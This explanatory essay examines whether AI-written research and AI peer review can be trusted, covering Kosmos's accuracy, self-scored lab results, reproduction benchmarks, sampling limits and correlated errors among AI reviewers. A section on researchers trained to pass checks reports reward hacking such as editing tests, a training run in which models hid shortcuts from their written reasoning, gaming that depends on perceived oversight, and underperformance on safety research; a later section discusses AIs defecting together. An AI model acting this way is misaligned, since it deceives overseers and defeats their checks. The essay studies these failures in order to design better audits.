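Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific in San Francisco, analyses data that people have already collected. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a run lasts up to 12 hours and, on average, executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Many AI agents work in parallel and share their findings through a running set of notes, which the developers call a "world model". Nobody could use these notes to prove that an AI system is safe.

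To measure accuracy, experts checked 102 statements from three reports. They could not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature.

| Kind of statement | Share the experts found accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

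Kosmos did worst on interpretation, the part closest to building a theory. Only 11 of its 19 interpretive statements were accurate, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 77%. The evaluators found that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. Mitchener and colleagues think it also confuses statistically significant results with scientifically important ones.

Each discovery in a Kosmos report consists of about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and a report with three or four discoveries would contain 15 to 21 errors. Readers can trace every claim to code or a published paper, which makes Kosmos much easier to audit than AlphaFold, but someone has to do the tracing. Research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that the findings of one run would have taken them six months. The developers say that picking out the valuable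 findings takes experts a lot of time, and that no automated method could do it reliably.

### Experiments in the physical world

In biology and chemistry, people have usually done the experiments that test an AI's ideas. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from July, reviews the best-known successes, including antibody fragments that bind to coronavirus variants and a possible drug for an eye disease. In every case, people had chosen the problem and done the physical experiments. At least one celebrated result was a mechanism that human researchers had already found but not yet published. It was therefore a poor example of a discovery, but it was a useful test of the AI because the answer was unpublished. CASP withholds its protein structures for the same reason. The roadmap found no verified case of an AI making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment without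 human help.

Laboratories have since become more automated. In September, Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026) described a robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that chooses questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with little human intervention. In November, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 experimental steps, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). The automation is impressive, but the number of steps a laboratory completes doesn't indicate how many of its conclusions are right.

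机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. A laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 (8%) bound their targets strongly enough to meet a threshold fixed in advance. An 8% success rate can be very useful in drug research, because the test removes the failures before anyone depends on them, but a world model with only 8% of its assumptions true would be worthless.

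A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows the risk of letting a system score its own work. In 2023 its developers announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The robot mixed and heated powders, and software interpreted X-ray measurements to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. Outside chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the developers published a correction in January 2026, revising their claims about both the novelty of the materials and the success of the attempts. The correction took more than two years and depended on chemists who could read the X-ray patterns without the software.

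### Cheap reruns and expensive replications

AI adds to the number of claims that need checking, but it also makes it much less work to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. In 2024 Zachary Siegel and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether AI agents could do this for 90 published papers. On the hardest version of the task, in which the agent had to install and run everything itself, the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, who had helped create the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%. Its score under automatic grading was 78%, but people who reviewed the answers marked wrong found many of them acceptable.

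The researchers had chosen papers whose code was known to work. In SCORE, the large project on the social sciences, data were available for only about a quarter of the papers, and no AI can rerun an analysis without the data. Reproduction by AI would therefore help most if journals required authors to publish their data and code.

Rebuilding a study from its written description is harder. In April 2025, researchers at OpenAI asked AI agents to recreate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On three of the papers, doctoral-level researchers given 48 hours earned 41%. AI agents have since improved so much at long programming tasks that these scores are a poor guide to what they can do today.

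Kosmos went beyond rerunning code by choosing its own analysis. Mitchener and colleagues gave it data from an experiment on how cooling protects the brains of mice, but not the original team's conclusions, which were still unpublished. Kosmos identified the same main chemical pathway. Nine of its 15 most affected substances were also on the original team's list, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. Such agreement makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it isn't evidence against a mistake in the experiment, which involved 17 mice, because Kosmos used the same measurements.

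Repeated analysis by AI could also show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. SCORE recruited at least five analysts per paper to test this, and an AI system could run hundreds of analyses for each paper. But hundreds of runs of one model would be less informative than the work of hundreds of independent analysts.

Replication in the stricter sense requires new data, and here AI saves much less. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where every test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Each valid replication in the Brazilian project cost roughly $2,300, so replicating 10,000 claims at that rate would cost about $23 million. Robotic laboratories may lower the cost, but they cannot shorten experiments that have to wait for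 mice to age.

### Two hundred checks for 10,000 claims

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 claims a month. People choose 200 of them at random, check them thoroughly and find no errors. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that less than 1.5% (3/200) of the claims are flawed. That still allows up to about 150 flawed claims a month.

A clean sample would be a great improvement on Kosmos, since 200 statements with its error rate would include about 41 errors. The true number of flawed claims might also be far below 150, or even zero. But if $N$ is the number of claims and $n$ the number of checks, all of them clean, the limit is

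$$\text{flawed claims} \leq N \times \frac{3}{n}$$

so it depends only on the share of claims that people check. At 2%, the limit is 150 whether the system makes 10,000 claims or a million. If the system made 100,000 claims a month and people still checked 200, the limit would rise to 1,500.

Checkers can combine results from several months. If they found no flaws for a year, they would have checked 2,400 claims, and the limit would be 150 flawed claims for the whole year instead of 150 a month. But this holds only if the system stays the same, and developers now replace their models every few months. The calculation also assumes that checkers notice every flaw; if they notice only half, the limit doubles to 300.

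Developers of a safety guarantee could use people's time better by identifying the claims the proof relies on. If it relies on 20 claims and each has a 1.5% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 26% ($1 - 0.985^{20}$). Checking all 20 would use a tenth of the month's 200 checks. But a proof about a hospital or a power grid might rely on thousands of claims.

### More results and less understanding

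The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett think AI may also make scientists worse at noticing what they have missed. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they warn of a kind of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They start from the finding that people who rely on someone else's knowledge tend to overestimate their own. A scientist whose AI tool predicts well may come to believe she understands why its predictions come true.

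Under the second illusion, scientists may think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. Kosmos, for example, works best on clean, well-labelled data and does poorly with images and raw genetic sequences. A field that relied on it could unknowingly neglect questions that need images or raw sequences. The third illusion is that an AI has no point of view, although its training data and its developers' choices give it one.

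If most scientists use the same few AI systems, they will tend to ask similar questions and make the same mistakes. Messeri and Crockett compare this to monoculture in farming. A farmer who plants a single variety of wheat may get a larger harvest, but one disease can destroy all of it.

There is some evidence that research is narrowing. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. The range of topics in the AI-assisted research was almost 5% smaller. The difference is modest, and AI may not have caused all of it, because scientists who use AI may already prefer topics with plenty of data. Most of the papers also predate systems like Kosmos.

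When an AI builds a world model, Messeri and Crockett's argument matters most for the people who audit the model. Auditors who wrongly believe they understand it will probably search less carefully for errors, and if they all learned the subject from the same AI, they may share its blind spots.

### Whether flawed AIs could correct one another

The essay *Automating Science with AI?* grants that AI systems reason unreliably and cope badly with unfamiliar situations, but points out that human scientists have blind spots too. They once believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, and they still favour evidence for their own theories. Science works anyway because it is a collective procedure that tends to cancel out individual biases. A group of AI systems that criticised one another might therefore do reliable science even if none of them was reliable alone.

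If 11 AI systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 98.8% of the time. But suppose that on 10% of questions all the systems have learned the same misconception. Each could still be right 80% of the time overall, but the majority would be right only about 90% of the time, and adding more systems with the same misconception would not correct the shared errors.

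The essay concludes that automated science is possible in principle and plausible in practice. The example does not refute this, but it shows that the argument depends on how much the systems' errors differ. AI coding agents from five companies failed together far more often than independent programs would, and AI weather models tended to miss the same record-breaking events. Human communities also share errors, as psychologists discovered when they began repeating their experiments. There is no obvious reason a community of AI systems could never do as well as a human one, but nobody should assume that it will before measuring how often the systems fail together.

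*Automating science* (2026), a blog post on the same question, accepts that many unreliable sources can support a reliable conclusion if they are diverse and fit together, provided that people can estimate how reliable each source is. People can usually do this for a laboratory instrument but seldom for complicated software. The post also asks who would vouch for a fully automated science after a few decades. Today's experts could inspect the machine, but if it did all later research, nobody would gain the practical experience needed to replace them. On this view, a society that wants to audit AI-built theories has to keep training human scientists, even if it no longer needs them to make discoveries.

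Scientists can also use experiments to correct errors, a check that debate among AI systems would lack. Critics of the A-Lab results could point to X-ray patterns that did not depend on anyone's opinion. AI systems that only read papers and argued about them would have to rely on the published literature, including the findings that do not replicate.

AI systems could in some respects be better members of a scientific community than people. They have no careers to protect, and they can repeat other people's work even if journal editors find it dull. Human researchers often leave negative results unpublished. The AI Scientist's successful paper reported one, although the workshop had asked for such results. But training gives AI systems something like incentives of their own.

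### Researchers trained to pass checks

Developers improve an AI by rewarding outputs that pass some test, which can also teach it to pass without doing the intended work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a programming agent might make a failing test pass by editing the test. A sound proof checker leaves little room for reward hacking in mathematics, but in most other sciences a result can pass every available check and still be false.

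Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model took a shortcut. In October 2026, Google described its analysis of an existing training run that penalised shortcuts in the written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

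If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its written reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the model only by that reasoning would have thought it was cheating less.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Even at the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. The result does not show that the model meant to deceive anyone, since training favours whatever scores well. The run also did not study AI-written science, so we cannot infer from it how many AI-written papers contain hidden flaws.

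A record can become less informative when developers train a model on it, and scientists rely on records such as laboratory notebooks and descriptions of methods. Suppose a company rewarded an AI researcher whenever reviewers found no fault in its report. The AI might learn to do better analyses, or to leave out the failed analyses that would have made reviewers suspicious. Both would raise its score, and the reviewers could not tell from the reports which had happened.

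The calculation about 10,000 claims becomes less reassuring too. It assumes that the 200 checked claims are typical of the rest, but an AI may work more carefully when it expects a check. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and about its grader's ability. Checkers can reduce this problem by drawing their sample only after the AI has submitted all its claims. The AI might still learn that some kinds of claim, such as those that need a two-year animal study, almost never get checked.

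The newest models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But in November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research, the kind of work that building a world model would involve.

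As the Google run showed, a fall in detected cheating can mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. Efroni separates the two by planting opportunities to cheat in programming tasks and using a program to check whether the AI took them, so the test doesn't depend on the AI's account of its own work or on another AI's judgement. Scientists could similarly hide known faults, such as a mislabelled group of mice, in the datasets they give to AI researchers and count how many reports mention them. They would learn how often the AI reports the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

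## AI peer review: when AI also does the criticism

AI systems already both write and review research. The largest trials of AI review have been at machine-learning conferences, which are short of human reviewers. AAAI, one of the biggest, received more than 30,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. An AI-built world model would be even harder to review, since it could contain far more claims than human critics could read. AI critics could read all of them, but they might overlook the same mistakes as the AI systems that built the model.

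### AI reviewers at four conferences

At Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, AI systems were both the lead authors and the first reviewers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who could not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

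The three models differed widely in harshness. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. On the 79 papers that experts also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.9 points on average, Claude's by 1.1 and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its experiments were incomplete or its results cherry-picked. No expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the trial cannot show how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away.

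At ICLR 2026, many reviewers used AI on their own initiative. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI wrote 15,899 of the reviews in full and played some part in more than half. Emi's company sells the detector used for this estimate, but in a control test on reviews from 2022, the detector never labelled a fully human review as fully AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave higher scores, which Emi takes as a sign that reviewers relied on AI for their judgement as well as the writing. Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may also be more lenient to begin with.

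*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 8,015 ICLR papers that had received both. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for the average AI score. This gap is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it seems, because most of the reviews were human, which probably made the human averages less noisy, and the people who made the decisions had read the human reviews.

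AAAI ran the first official trial on this scale. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in the full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system produced the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each, using computing credits donated by OpenAI. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

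In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor points and contained more technical errors of their own. Among the reviewers and officials, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. People chose whether to respond, so the figures may not represent everyone who took part.

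In 2026, ICML, another leading conference, took part in an experiment on rules for AI use. Researchers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a stricter policy and 912 to a more permissive one, then compared the two groups' reviews on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Some ICML reviewers ignored the rules, which can make such an experiment understate a policy's effect. According to Baumann and colleagues, ICML rejected 497 papers after catching reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway.

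### Comparisons with expert reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human reviews from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on draft papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 drafts, and GPT-5.5 compared each of the 134 human reviews with Claude's. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 rated the AI review higher every time. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written one review in each pair, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

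The AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington rewrote the human ones in the AI's style, which suggests that the AI judge wasn't simply favoring AI writing. The editors' preference is harder to attribute to that bias, although they saw only ten pairs. A more serious limitation is that the judges compared only what the reviews said, so a fatal mistake that both reviews missed would not count against either. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved.

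Other comparisons from 2026 had mixed results. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, mentions one at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals.

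| Reviewer | Points that were correct | Points that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their points were worth making. A limit of five points per review probably helped them, since a person who lists 20 points will include some minor ones.

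No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, and 82% of these were correct. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and showed that readers could not tell which of two methods had been used. The expert who assessed this point was impressed, and said that checking code took too much time to do regularly. But AI reviewers also criticized papers for omitting things they had included. Claude said an air pollution study ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to correcting it.

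In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had AI plant 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then tested how many of the errors 12 AI reviewers could find. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The best systems found 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. A panel of AI models decided whether each review had found an error, and the researchers compared its decisions with a human judge's on only one paper.

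### Evidence that models share mistakes

A second AI reviewer could make up for these gaps if it missed different errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues studied the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers would tempt anybody.

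Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied how AI models judge one another. Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so the researchers measured how much more they agreed than their accuracy would explain. AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. An AI critic may therefore be too easy on a world model built by a system like itself.

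Newer work on peer review supports the same conclusion. Kim, Yoon and colleagues took pairs of points, one from each of two reviews of the same paper, and counted how many pairs made the same criticism of the same thing. The share was 20.9% for two AI reviewers and 3.4% for two human reviewers. Part of this sixfold difference arises because AI reviews were shorter, with 4.2 points on average compared with 8.8 in human reviews. A typical AI point had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review (0.209 × 4.2), and a typical human point had about 0.3 in another person's (0.034 × 8.8). By this rough measure, AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as human reviewers.

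Baumann and colleagues had AI agents score 60 ICLR papers. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. At Agents4Science, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.48 with one another.

Two good reviewers should both notice the worst mistake in a paper, so overlap is not always a fault. These figures measure how often AI reviewers make the same comments, but safety depends more on whether they overlook the same errors. The test in which AI agents from five vendors wrote programs that failed together is more direct evidence about this. The newer results are consistent with those of 2025, but they do not establish how often today's best models overlook the same error.

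### Twenty AIs with a fault in common

Dalrymple thinks a group of AIs can contain the failures of its members. On The Cognitive Revolution, he imagined 20 AIs working together, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per day of "defecting", or turning against the people it works for. He said a majority would never vote to defect. Dalrymple was discussing misbehaviour and not peer review, but the same arithmetic applies whenever a majority has to fail. If $p$ is each AI's daily chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance that at least 11 fail on the same day is

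$$\sum_{k=11}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-28}$$

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects all 20 AIs at once, such as a misleading document that they all read. The chance of a joint failure is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000 per day. Over a year this comes to about 3.6% ($1 - 0.9999^{365}$). Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor, and almost all of the risk depends on it:

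| Share of failures common to all 20 | Chance of joint failure per day | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 10²⁸ | practically zero |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 17% |

If the share of failures with a common cause stayed the same, adding another 180 AIs would not change the last three rows. That share would have to be below three in a million to bring the risk down to one in a million per year.

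Labenz asked how different the AIs would need to be. Dalrymple said that different system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's character, were probably enough, and that using different models as well would be very good. He expects about five developers to remain competitive. If each supplied four of the 20 AIs, a fault in one company's training would affect only four votes, and faults at two companies only eight. This would protect against one developer's mistake, but less against causes of failure that companies share, such as similar training data. Elliot Kim's results suggest that such causes exist, but they concern wrong answers to test questions and don't show how often AIs would defect together.

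Criticism follows a different rule, because one critic who notices a mistake may be enough to expose it. Adding critics still doesn't help with errors that none of them can detect, and heeding every critic means dealing with more false objections. If each of 20 critics independently objected to 5% of sound claims, 64% of sound claims would draw at least one objection ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), and someone would have to check these objections.

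### Measuring the common share

Watching Dalrymple's group of AIs at work would take too long to show how often their failures share a common cause. Twenty AIs that each fail once in 1,000 days produce one failure every 50 days. By the rule of three, 30 failures with no common cause among them would show that the share of failures with a common cause is probably below 10%. Collecting 30 failures would take about four years, and collecting the 300 needed to lower that limit to 1% would take 41 years.

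Planted errors would give an answer much sooner, at least for critics. Testers could give the same flawed documents to many AI critics and record which errors each one missed. They could then compare how often critics missed the same error with how often that would happen if their misses were independent, as Knight and Leveson did for programs. Zubeldia and colleagues have published their planted errors and the verdicts on each review, so anyone could start with those. Testers could then change only the prompts, then the model, then the company. If critics with different prompts still missed the same errors almost as often, changing the prompts would not be enough to make their misses independent.

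The benchmark results suggest one shared weakness. In the astrophysics papers, 11 of the 12 systems found at most 27% of the planted errors about what other papers had said. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found 47% and was the only system required to open the cited papers. Its advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better. Adding a critic that works differently may therefore help more than adding another model that works the same way.

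AI planted these errors, so the test may leave out kinds of mistake that AI systems would not plant. Testers could add real errors that scientists discovered only after the models' training ended. Measuring how often AIs misbehave together would be harder, since an AI that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends.

### Longino's conditions for criticism

Criticism can also fail because of how a community handles it. Helen Longino named four conditions under which criticism makes a community's conclusions more objective. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, uses them to argue that scientists should openly debate the AI tools that evaluate their work. The conditions can also apply to AI critics themselves.

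Longino's first condition is that there be public venues where people can criticise one another's evidence and methods. AI critics can easily meet this condition if organisers let them. Agents4Science published all its papers and reviews, and Emi could estimate the share of AI-written reviews at ICLR because ICLR makes its reviews public. A company whose AI critics examined its world model in private would not meet the condition.

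Her second condition is uptake, which means that people respond to criticism by changing their views or by defending them with new arguments or data. Only 14% of the AAAI reviewers and officials surveyed said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. Some had good reason to ignore it, but a critic that people habitually ignore provides little protection. The AI critic also has to respond to replies. Kim, Yoon and colleagues offer an AI reviewer that lets authors dispute a criticism, which the AI then defends or withdraws. A sycophantic AI might withdraw criticisms too readily.

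Critics and authors also need shared standards, so that they can agree on what would settle a dispute. AI reviewers often lacked these standards. The scientists in Kim and Yoon's study complained most often that the AI did not know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis, but teams at CERN normally keep those details to themselves. A field's norms can also be bad, however. Psychologists once considered very small samples normal, and a critic who did not know this might have objected sooner.

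Longino calls her fourth condition tempered equality of intellectual authority. Everyone's arguments deserve a hearing, whatever their status, although people can earn more weight by showing competence. Agreement should not result from money or power. AI critics can earn weight by finding planted errors in tests, but it is unclear how to count them, because 20 copies of one model do not provide 20 points of view. If most critics ran on the most popular company's model, its market share would determine what counted as a consensus. Lee describes this condition as engagement with diverse perspectives, and the overlap between AI reviews suggests that an all-AI panel would have trouble meeting it.

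### Scores used beyond their purpose

Lee mainly warns about how people use the results of AI evaluation. She describes a mistake called inference by false ascent, in which people take a measure made for one purpose, give it a grander name, and use it for other purposes that the name seems to cover. For example, librarians first used the journal impact factor to decide which journals to buy. It came to stand for "scientific impact", and people used it to judge individual articles and scientists.

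Lee's main AI example is a set of models published in 2020 that predicted with 65% to 78% accuracy whether studies would replicate. The models had learned to predict the verdicts of replication teams, who judged that 39% of the studies in the training data had replicated. When researchers pooled the original data with the new data, 68% of the results held up. A model trained on the teams' verdicts is a poor guide to whether a result will hold up in the pooled data, and Lee considers the pooled data more relevant to how much confidence a claim deserves. The models' developers nevertheless recommended using them to improve confidence in findings.

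The same could happen with a world model. The organisers of Agents4Science adjusted their AI reviewers' instructions until the scores tracked human scores on past ICLR papers, so a high score predicts that conference reviewers would like a paper. A developer who treated that score as the probability that an assumption about power lines is true would make the mistake Lee describes. Authors can also raise such scores without improving the science, as Baumann and colleagues found when they had AI rewrite papers. AAAI avoided much of this danger by asking its system for written criticism without a score.

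### The work left for people

AI critics are already worth using to check arithmetic, code, statistics and consistency between the parts of a long document. They do not get bored, and they find real errors that experts have missed, so a developer who left them out of an audit would discard good evidence. The results also suggest which work people should keep doing themselves.

People are still better at judging what matters. The most frequent complaint in written comments on the AAAI trial was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly. In a test with planted errors, AAAI's system did worst on errors about significance, finding 45% of them. An auditor of a world model faces similar questions, such as whether a missing link between an epidemic and electricity demand could lead to a blackout. Newer models may do better, so people should repeat such tests before deciding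 how much of this work to hand over to AI.

Someone also has to decide what each check is for and take responsibility for the decision that follows. Turner would let AI help authors improve their papers but leave an accountable editor to choose what to publish. ICLR took a similar approach when it looked for careless AI-written reviews, using detection software to flag suspicious cases and relying on senior members of the conference to confirm them.

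Supervising AI critics could take as much work as they save. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas, who points out that judging an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper oneself. A developer could get around this by having experts review, without AI, a random sample of the claims that every AI critic had passed. Any mistakes they found would be the kind that adding more AI critics is least likely to catch, because all the existing ones had missed them. The work would also keep the experts in practice. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that relying on AI would erode reviewing skills.
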